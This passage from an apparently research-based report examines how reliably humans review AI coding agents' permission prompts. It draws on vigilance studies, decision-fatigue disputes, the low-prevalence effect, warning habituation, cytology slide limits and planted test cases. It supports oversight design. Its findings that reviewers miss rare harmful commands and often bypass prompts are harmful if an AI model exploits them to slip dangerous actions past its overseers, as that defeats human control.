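The field study is limited evidence about working for a full hour, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and sessions in the longer group averaged 35 minutes. The screeners also worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. But *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) also found no decline in performance, in a simulation where one group worked for 60 minutes without a break. Decline may take more than an hour to appear. Ghylin and colleagues tested professional screeners in four one-hour blocks and found that they detected fewer threats after the first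 hour. They also raised fewer false alarms and worked faster, so they seem to have become more reluctant to stop a bag without losing any ability to recognise a threat.

### Two hundred mammograms in a row

The best evidence on long runs of real decisions comes from breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts in their normal work. They tracked experts' performance over runs of up to 200 women's mammograms read without a gap of 20 minutes or more.

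The experts found cancer at the same rate throughout. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms. The average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. Most experts spent more than two hours reading in a run of 200.

A hidden difference between early and late cases probably doesn't explain this pattern. Two experts read each woman's mammograms separately, and in half of the original trial they went through each batch in opposite orders. The cases that one expert read early were the ones the other read late, but both experts still became faster and recalled fewer women.

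A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small decline in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases, the number of cancers that radiologists detected fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5%, while false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000. That is 50 fewer false recalls for each additional missed cancer, so the two changes would cancel out under Turan's penalty ratio of 50 to 1.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general attention limit of tens of decisions. The English experts made 200 consequential decisions in a row, at about a minute each, with no loss in detection. But they were specialists who set their own pace, took breaks when they chose, had no other task to finish and had most of the evidence in front of them. A developer answering prompts in the middle of other work has few of these advantages, so the English results show what people can do under good conditions, not what a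 typical user does.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

Research on vigilance is about the effort of watching. The theory of decision fatigue holds that deciding is also tiring, and that after many decisions people fall back on the choice that takes the least thought, which for someone answering permission prompts is approval.

The most famous evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a food break. They assumed that the order of cases was effectively random, and took the pattern to mean that tired judges default to the easier option of refusing parole.

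Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly short ones at the end of the session. He simulated judges who planned this way and never tired, and the simulation reproduced part of the decline in favourable rulings.

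According to *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), the critics' main conclusion was that the original parole study overestimated the effect. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results. The parole study therefore gives no usable estimate of how fast decisions deteriorate. It also measured how often judges refused parole, not how often they were wrong.

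Large experiments have found little support for the theory behind decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces the idea to Roy Baumeister's strength model, in which self-control draws on a finite supply and each decision uses some of it up, an effect called ego depletion. To test for it, psychologists usually give people a demanding task and then measure their self-control on another. In 2016, 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants repeated one such experiment and found an effect close to zero. In 2021, another 36-laboratory project with more than 3,500 participants found an effect almost as small. These experiments used tasks that last minutes, so they don't rule out exhaustion after a day of hard review, but they remove much of the reason to expect that a few dozen short decisions will use up a person's judgement.

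Andersson and colleagues looked for decision fatigue among nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each patient needs to be seen on a five-level scale. They preregistered the study, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They expected tired nurses to choose their own usual rating for each type of complaint more often, and to rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

The main comparison was between morning-shift and afternoon-shift nurses in the early afternoon, when their shifts overlap. Calls went to whichever nurse was available, so both shifts dealt with the same mix of patients. By then, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about 35 minutes and taken about four.

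The two shifts made almost the same decisions. The morning nurses' odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher (95% credible interval: 6% lower to 20% higher), and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher (interval: roughly 0 to 0.10). In a separate comparison of calls just before and just after a break, both differences were in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

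Andersson and colleagues emphasise their calculation that the data are at least 22 times more likely if fatigue has no effect than if it has one. That figure depends partly on how large an effect the analysis allowed for in advance. Theirs allowed for very large effects, which makes "no effect" look better by comparison. The intervals are a safer guide, and they are consistent with a small effect on the nurses' ratings but not with anything like the collapse in the parole study.

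In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning and to 19.3% at about six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues think a changing mix of calls is a more likely cause than nurses becoming more cautious as they tire, because the difference almost disappeared when they compared fresh and tired nurses at the same time of day. A company that plots its reviewers' approval rate by time of day could likewise mistake a change in the agents' work for reviewer fatigue.

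The study of nurses measured which ratings they chose but not whether those ratings were correct, so mistakes could have increased without changing the overall pattern. The nurses also had software to guide them through each call and typically took only 21 calls a shift, at a median of 6.6 minutes each, so the study is weak evidence about someone who makes several hundred quick decisions.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy falls as people make more judgements in a day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings, which became less accurate when financial analysts issued many in a day. However, analysts who issue more forecasts in a day have less time for each. They can also choose the order in which they cover companies, and may leave those they know least until last. The result is a reason for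 caution about busy days, but it can't separate the effect of repeated decisions from the effect of haste.

### Over a whole day, and after a break

There is strong evidence that performance declines within an hour when people watch for brief, rare signals at a pace they don't control. When people inspect items that stay in view, the evidence is strong only under a heavy load. At a moderate pace, airport screeners showed no clear decline in detection over sessions of up to an hour, and the English mammography experts showed none over runs that usually lasted more than two hours.

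Nobody has established that the number of decisions alone causes a comparable decline over a working day. The nurses' choices hardly differed after six and a half hours. Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, checked 1,006 X-ray reports from a Finnish study and found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts. There were only 67 missed findings and 32 false ones, so they could easily have overlooked a moderate difference, and they note that earlier studies had found more errors in the evening and at night. Night work also brings lack of sleep, which can impair reviewers even when they have made hardly any decisions.

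None of these studies followed a person through several hundred permission prompts in a day. Their results make it unlikely that judgement suddenly collapses after a few dozen careful decisions, but they don't rule out a slow decline over hundreds.

Whether a break helps depends on what has declined. Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest, and even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it. Feedback on performance also helped, but urging the observers to pay attention did not.

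Breaks have helped less when people inspect at their own pace. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners who rested for ten minutes after every 20 felt less distress than those who worked straight through, but they performed no better. Chavaillaz and colleagues found no difference in performance among novices who took ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they wished. After a break, especially a long one, the mammography experts were slower and more willing to recall women, so they raised more false alarms but found no more cancers.

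A rested reviewer of agent actions might likewise reject more proposals, both safe and dangerous. That would be worthwhile if the reviewer can recognise the dangers they miss but has stopped looking for them. However, rest can't be the main remedy for what happened in Anthropic's test, because testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session, after few prompts, still approved it about 83% of the time.

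## Why rare dangers slip past reviewers

A rested reviewer can still approve a dangerous command if they expect every command to be harmless. Agent work encourages this expectation because danger is rare, so a guess of "harmless" is nearly always right. Approval prompts also look alike, and people respond less to something they have seen many times.

### How expectation changes a decision

In signal detection theory, every proposal gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Harmful proposals look more dangerous on average, but the two groups overlap. A harmless clean-up script can look alarming, and a data leak can look like a routine upload. Sensitivity, d′, measures the distance between the two averages. The criterion is the level of apparent danger at which the reviewer starts to reject, and it comes from the same two rates:

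c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

A reviewer who catches 84% of harmful proposals and rejects 16% of harmless ones has a criterion of 0. A reviewer who catches 50% of harmful proposals and rejects 2.3% of harmless ones has the same sensitivity but a criterion of 1. A positive criterion means that the reviewer leans towards approval.

The best criterion depends on prevalence as well as on the cost of each error. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a proposal is harmful are:

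odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Under Turan's penalties of 50 for a catastrophe and 1 for a stop, a stop is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%. If 2% of proposals are harmful, the chance is already at that threshold before the reviewer reads anything, so the slightest sign of danger justifies a stop. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer needs to see signs that are about 20 times more likely to appear in a harmful proposal than in a harmless one.

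The table shows the rates that minimise the total penalty for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, assuming that impressions of harmful and harmless proposals follow bell curves of equal width.

| Prevalence | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 44% |
| 2% | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 0.6% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, this reviewer approves more than two thirds of the harmful proposals with no loss of skill. The result also depends on whose priorities the reviewer applies. For a developer who considers a needless rejection as bad as a harmful approval, the best strategy at that prevalence catches fewer than 1% of the harmful proposals.

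### Experiments with rare targets

Psychologists have found that people become more reluctant to report a target as targets become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had luggage screeners and doctors looking for tumours in mind when they wrote *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People in their experiment missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Untrained people may miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of displays or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

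Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among specialists doing their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They added the cases slowly enough to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of mammograms. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic but 12% in the laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

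The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between it and the clinic. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since people should try harder when they believe that real patients depend on them. It is also unclear whether only the criterion changed. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance. According to the formulas, false positives in the clinic should have dropped to about 10% if sensitivity had stayed the same. The radiologists may therefore have been somewhat worse at recognising cancer in the clinic, although averaging over readers with different criteria can distort this comparison.

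*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices, so expertise alone may not protect a reviewer. The real effect could be smaller, because the least precise studies tended to report the largest shifts and the team had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

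Few of these studies tested a prevalence below 1%, though dangerous actions may be that rare in most agent work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players seem to have adjusted to how often they saw each kind of item, so a reviewer who regularly catches reckless deletions could still miss an unusual data leak.

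Some of these results may overstate what happens at an approval gate. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger change in criterion when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without such feedback, the criterion moved the other way, and people began to count borderline cases as targets once real ones became rare. Reviewers of agent actions are seldom told whether they were right, so their criterion may shift less than it does in the laboratory. But if work carries on normally after each approval, they may treat that as confirmation.

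Besides adopting a higher criterion, people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. A reviewer makes this error when they read "git push", which uploads code, but don't read where the code is going. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 60 people and, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that people can get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it before they have finished looking. If a reviewer does this with the "approve" button, the command may start running before they notice the mistake.

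The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback about which parts of the display people hadn't looked at. When people instead had to pick the item that most resembled the target, rarity no longer made them miss more. But the effect came back when another team then asked people whether the item they had picked was a target. A reviewer who has to name the riskiest of ten actions might read all ten more closely, but would still need a criterion for stopping one.

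Nearly all of this research is about finding objects in pictures, and nobody seems to have tested how reviewers respond when harmful agent actions become rarer. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the proposals were harmful, and volunteers who saw the consequence summary caught 76% of them while rejecting 14% of the harmless ones. If harm became rare and these volunteers could still tell harmful proposals from harmless ones equally well, but rejected only 3% of the harmless ones, a rough estimate from the formulas is that their catch rate would fall to about 46%. With the plain prompt, it would fall from 45% to about 27%.

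### What repetition does

Seeing a prompt repeatedly can weaken a person's response to it, an effect called habituation, even if the danger hasn't become any rarer. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues measured this with brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning and fell further with more viewings. The drop was smaller for warnings that changed their appearance. The scans show that people process a repeated warning less, but they don't show how many bad decisions follow.

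A habit formed with one program may carry over to another. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, and Böhme and Köpsell suspected that years of clicking through such agreements had taught people to accept automatically. If so, someone who installs a coding agent may treat even its first permission prompt as a formality. This could help explain why Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even early in a session.

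People do heed some warnings. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt measured responses to more than 25 million browser warnings. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, and Chrome users past about a quarter. When the warning concerned a website's security certificate, Firefox users continued about a third of the time and Chrome users 70% of the time. Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's design can greatly affect how people respond. Malware warnings also appear only when the browser flags a site as suspicious, whereas many permission prompts appear before routine commands.

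Doctors face a similar problem with software that warns them about drug interactions or reminds them of overdue tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied the alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

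Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the amount of work itself, measured by the number of patients and visits. Clinicians also didn't become less responsive to a newly introduced reminder over the following months. This suggests that people stop responding when many alerts come close together and tell them nothing new, even if their total workload is manageable. The study observed existing differences between clinicians and visits, so it can't prove that removing repeated alerts would restore attention. It also measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, and ignoring an unhelpful alert can be the right decision.

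Users of coding agents report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

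About 77% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said they look harder at unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if the danger is visible. A reviewer who relaxes when a request looks familiar would have little reason to question the report.csv attachment in Hossain and colleagues' invoice case. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than say so, since respondents were describing their own behaviour.

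### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users approve 97% of Claude Code prompts, but they may still be reviewing them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If five prompts in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, which is more than real users do.

Two people can also approve the same share with opposite results. Suppose each rejects 30 of those 1,000 prompts. One rejects all five harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones, for a catch rate of 100%. The other rejects 30 harmless prompts and approves every harmful one, for a catch rate of zero. The approval rate is 97% in both cases. It can only set an upper limit:

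catch rate ≤ rejection rate / prevalence

If 10% of prompts were harmful, a reviewer who rejected 3% of all prompts could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. If 3% or fewer were harmful, you couldn't tell from the approval rate whether the reviewer caught all of them, some or none.

The same caution applies to the 39% of plans that users reject, because those may not be the dangerous ones. Salerno and colleagues describe a more direct test by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

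An approval rate also excludes actions that run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. About 62% of users have used that mode or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover anything run through Python or Node, which can execute code, and Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command.

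When users bypass prompts, people catch a smaller share of all harmful actions, however carefully they review the prompts they do see. If a quarter of harmful actions occur in sessions without prompts and reviewers catch 80% of the rest, people catch 60% overall. The real loss could be smaller if users bypass prompts mainly in isolated test environments, or larger if they do so mainly on long, ambitious tasks.

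Among reported accidents, absent review seems to be a bigger problem than careless review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 105 reports that involved user review, and its totals imply that 74 of them involved automatic approval alone. A clearer prompt would have made no difference in those cases unless it persuaded the user to turn prompts back on.

In the 31 reports with an uninformative prompt, a more alert reviewer might not have helped. One prompt was for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but executes whatever code the file contains. The study has no separate category for people who saw a clear prompt and missed the danger, so it can't show how often rarity or habituation was to blame. People may also be less willing to report an accident they could have prevented.

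### Planted test cases

An employer can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting harmful proposals among the real ones, as airports do with images of threats. Becker and colleagues explain that screeners who spot a planted image learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test for agent reviewers. The software would occasionally show a proposal that is wrong but harmless, and intercept it if the reviewer approved. They also suggest looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If the records show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would no longer say that a person approves the agent's material actions, even if its settings require approval. Their paper is a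 working draft and reports no results from such tests.

Planting test cases changes the reviewer behaviour it is meant to measure, because it makes danger more common. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, or about one per five-day week. Two planted cases a day would raise the prevalence from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and ten of every eleven harmful prompts would be tests. The measured catch rate would then apply to a reviewer under regular testing and could overstate how well the same person does without the tests, so the employer would need to keep planting cases for the figure to remain valid.

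In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 people searched for two rare targets, the letters T and O. Adding test trials raised their detection of the real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. The improvement didn't require telling people how they had done on the tests, which suggests that the tests helped mainly by making people believe that targets were more common.

Most of that improvement was for the letter that appeared in 80% of the tests, where detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Eye tracking in a related experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the frequently tested letter. If an employer plants only file deletions, reviewers may therefore get better at noticing deletions but not leaks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives another reason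 to expect only modest gains, since inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

The tests also have to resemble real danger. If reviewers can recognise a test by an odd file name, or if the cases are too obvious, the measured catch rate will be too high. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names and matching records, and none of the radiologists reported noticing a planted case.

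The main practical obstacle is the number of cases needed. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new approval screen raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of planted cases for each screen:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, n is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80. At two planted cases a day, one reviewer would need 40 working days with each screen. Distinguishing 80% from 75% would take about 1,090 cases per screen, or more than two working years with each.

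Planting ten cases a day would cut the 40 days to eight, but it would also raise the prevalence in this example to almost 5%, making the test less like ordinary work. Eight reviewers with two planted cases a day each could finish in five days per screen. However, their combined result would measure the team's performance, and ten cases per person would be too few to judge whether any one reviewer can be trusted with the gate.

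## Daily volumes and legal caps in review professions

Some professions count how many decisions a person makes in a day and check a share of them afterwards. Their records can show whether experienced reviewers reach a limit at tens of decisions a day, and what kind of limit it is, though they can't provide a number for agent approvals. The clearest case is cytology, the study of cells under a microscope, because US law limits how many slides one person may examine in a day.

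### The 100-slide limit

In cervical screening, a cytotechnologist checks a smear of cells for cancer or changes that may lead to it. The job resembles reviewing agent actions at an approval gate because most slides are normal, marking a slide normal quickly keeps the queue moving, and a missed abnormality may go unnoticed for years.

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 led to a limit of 100 cytology slides per person in 24 hours, or one every 4.8 minutes over an eight-hour day. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the limit to a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report on "Pap mills", cut-rate laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, recalled that screeners before 1988 were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day, which leaves less than 2.4 minutes per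 slide over eight hours.

The limit of 100 was set in response to abuse, not by measuring what people can do. Moriarty told Paxton that it had no scientific backing. Pathologists still disagree. Some think 100 is too many for anyone, while others think certain screeners would do better above 100 because they get into a rhythm.

ASCT (2012), a society of cytotechnologists, reminded a federal advisory committee that the regulation sets 100 as an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on performance, and reconsider it at least every six months. But most laboratories seem to use the maximum as the default. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories, estimated that 95 to 99% of cytotechnologists have their personal limit set at 100.

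The limit also shrinks with the hours worked, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50 slides. A formula in a 2026 document on proposed rule changes from New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) works the same way, with a base of 80:

slides allowed = hours spent examining slides × 80 / 8

Breaks and other duties don't count as hours, so the rule limits pace as much as daily volume. Laboratories find it hard to follow. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own violation, because the staff checked that nobody had passed 100 but forgot to adjust that limit for hours.

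Daily limits vary widely between countries, which suggests that the US maximum of 100 slides is not close to a natural human limit. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the United Kingdom. Differences in laboratory methods may explain part of this range, but the threefold gap between the US and the UK more likely reflects how many misses each country will accept and how much it will spend to avoid them. Moriarty similarly advises laboratories to base the limit on the accuracy they want. If a screener catches 95% of abnormal slides at 40 a day, and the laboratory wants 95%, the limit should be 40.

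### How software doubled the limit

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out the 22 small areas, or fields of view, most likely to contain abnormal cells. A cytotechnologist can pass the slide if they find nothing wrong in those fields, but otherwise they have to examine all of it. The FDA allowed a cytotechnologist using the system to review up to 200 slides a day.

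Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, explains where the figure of 200 slides a day came from. The manufacturer's trial had eight cytotechnologists, and the fastest supposedly averaged 230 slides a day. That person screened for about 4.2 hours a day, so the real total must have been about 120 slides, which the trial scaled up to eight hours. In the trial of a competing device, nobody whose results were reported screened for more than five hours a day, yet the FDA approved 170 slides for a full day.

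Elsheikh's task force, set up by the American Society of Cytopathology, concluded that workload limits should not be set by extrapolation, because it ignores breaks and fatigue. The same objection applies to the figure of 650 agent approvals a day, which is extrapolated from Hossain and colleagues' short sessions.

The trials also left out work that screeners do every day, such as checking the patient's history and entering results. Elsheikh estimates that handling a slide takes 48 seconds and the computer work another 43, so 91 seconds go on each slide before anyone looks for abnormal cells. The time left for looking is:

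looking time = working time / number of items − handling time per item

A reviewer who examines 100 slides in eight hours has 288 seconds per slide, including 197 to look at it. Doubling the number to 200 leaves 144 seconds per slide and cuts the looking time by almost three quarters, to 53 seconds, or 2.4 seconds per field of view.

Agent approvals also have a handling time, since the reviewer has to open the log or find the file. If that takes 60 seconds, a reviewer making 40 decisions an hour has 90 seconds for each and 30 of those for judging the action. At 50 decisions an hour, only 12 seconds are left for judging. Output rises by 25% but judging time falls by 60%, so quality could drop sharply at a certain volume even if the reviewer isn't tired. That volume wouldn't be a hard ceiling, because it would change if the software opened the file for the reviewer.

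In 2011 the task force recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day with image assistance, screen for no more than seven hours a day and take compulsory breaks. It based the limit on hours partly on earlier research in which most screeners became less accurate after four hours. The airport and mammography studies covered less than four hours, so their steady detection rates might not last all day.

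The 70 is not a count of physical slides. Since 2010, a slide on which someone checks only the selected fields has counted as half, and one that also needs a full examination counts as one and a half. CAP Today, a pathology magazine, gives the example of a screener who sees 100 slides and fully examines 20 of them:

80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70

So a limit of "70 slides" allows this person to make 100 decisions. The limit is also meant as an average for the laboratory, and some screeners will exceed it.

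### Screeners at three speeds

The task force based its advice partly on an experiment at an Indianapolis laboratory. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) followed three cytotechnologists for eight weeks as they screened 9,667 smears with the ThinPrep system. The cytotechnologists worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim to exceed that pace by about 15%. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

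The average rose from 88 slides a day in the first phase to 118 in the last. Adding up the three screeners' individual results gives this pattern:

| Phase | Minutes per slide | Slides marked abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 5.0 | 10.4% |
| As fast as felt safe | 4.3 | 9.2% |
| About 15% faster again | 3.7 | 8.6% |

The share of abnormal slides that screeners missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. The true shares are probably higher, because rescreeners also miss abnormal slides. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening finds only about 30% of the original misses.

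The paper gives the final share of abnormal slides as 8.3%, but it also reports 300 abnormal slides in a phase with 3,107 slides, which is 9.7% and not clearly different from the share at the start. The individual results still suggest a real decline, though a less certain one than the paper implies. A second laboratory's study, with the same design but a different device, supports it. As three screeners there went from 77 to 114 slides a day, the share they marked abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

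Two changes in how people worked could explain the decline. They examined 20.1% of slides in full, down from 25.2%, and stopped glancing around the edges of the selected fields. They also required stronger signs before calling a cell atypical. One indication is that 58.6% of the slides they called atypical tested positive for high-risk types of human papillomavirus, up from 47.6%. In signal detection theory, this is a higher criterion, which people also adopt when targets are rare.

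In interviews afterwards, the three said they had set themselves quotas even though the researchers had told them there were none. Two had used a timer. They had stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. They sometimes couldn't tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier. None thought they could keep up the pace.

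The share of abnormal findings declined gradually in these results, with no sign of a collapse at 100 slides. According to Elsheikh's summary of the wider literature, workload made no difference to accuracy below about 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103, image assistance helped screeners find more of the serious abnormalities, but above 103 that benefit disappeared.

The pace of human review also affects how well software compares with it. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compares automated and manual screening across three large trials. Where people screened manually for less than six hours a day, with no more than 50 slides and at least six minutes per slide, automation detected 19% fewer abnormalities than they did. Where manual screening had no such limits, automation detected 7% more. The sites may have differed in other ways, but the software seems to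 do better only when compared with hurried people. The same could be true of Anthropic's test, whose testers also had coding to finish.

### Pharmacists and the prescriptions they query

A hospital pharmacist hands over the right drug and also judges whether the doctor should have prescribed it. The second job is effectively an approval gate, but a count of prescriptions doesn't distinguish it from the first.

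*Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) covers two large medical centres in Taiwan from 2012 to 2018. Each pharmacist handled an average of 52 prescriptions per working day. Out of every 10,000 prescriptions, pharmacists suggested a change to 30 and reported a dispensing error in eight. A typical pharmacist therefore suggested a change about once every six working days, so detected problems were rare.

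Pharmacists made fewer suggestions in months when their workload was higher, about 2% fewer for each additional prescription per pharmacist per day. The decline included cases where the hospital's software had already flagged an allergy or a drug interaction, so a correct warning may be of little use to someone without time to follow it up.

The link is only a correlation. During the study, the hospitals improved the software and paid pharmacists up to 100 Taiwan dollars (about US$3.30) for each suggestion. The average workload varied little from month to month, so the data are almost no help in predicting what would happen at 20 or 100 prescriptions a day.

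The results for dispensing errors are even less clear. A higher workload was associated with fewer reported errors over the whole period, but with slightly more from 2016 to 2018. Pharmacists report these errors themselves and may not have time to do so when they are busy. One of the hospitals recorded 13 errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other recorded one, though their pharmacists had almost the same workload. That gap may come from reporting or from the way each hospital works, but it is far larger than any effect of volume in the study.

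Taiwan's hospital accreditation rules set a norm for medical centres of 40 inpatient or 70 outpatient prescriptions per pharmacist per day. Shao and colleagues add that Japanese law allows a maximum of 40. These numbers can't be read as limits on review. Pharmacists in Taiwan do all of the dispensing without technicians, so most of the roughly nine minutes per prescription in an eight-hour day may go to tasks other than judging it.

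### Radiologists on call

Radiology shows why counting decisions can mislead. Bruls and Kwee (2020), in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, examined evening, night and weekend work at a large Dutch hospital. They weighted each scan by its complexity and the time and resources it needs, because a CT scan takes much longer to read than an X-ray. Between January 2006 and January 2020, the weighted workload quadrupled while the number of staff on call stayed the same. The number of X-rays fell, so a count of X-rays alone would have suggested that the work was getting easier.

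The quadrupling depends heavily on the starting point. The workload rose from 6,187 units in January 2006 to 15,172 a year later. From then to 2020 it rose by 62%, which is still a large increase for the same number of people.

Bruls and Kwee found no uniform maximum for on-call work and suggest that departments compare their current workload with that of previous years. This would show a manager that the load is growing, but a department that was already overloaded would be comparing itself with an unsafe year. Bruls and Kwee also didn't measure whether errors increased, so the experiment with radiologists reading at double speed is better evidence of harm.

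### Code review after output doubled

Software companies have long had something close to an approval gate for code. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. AI tools have greatly increased the number of pull requests, but the number of reviewers has not grown as fast.

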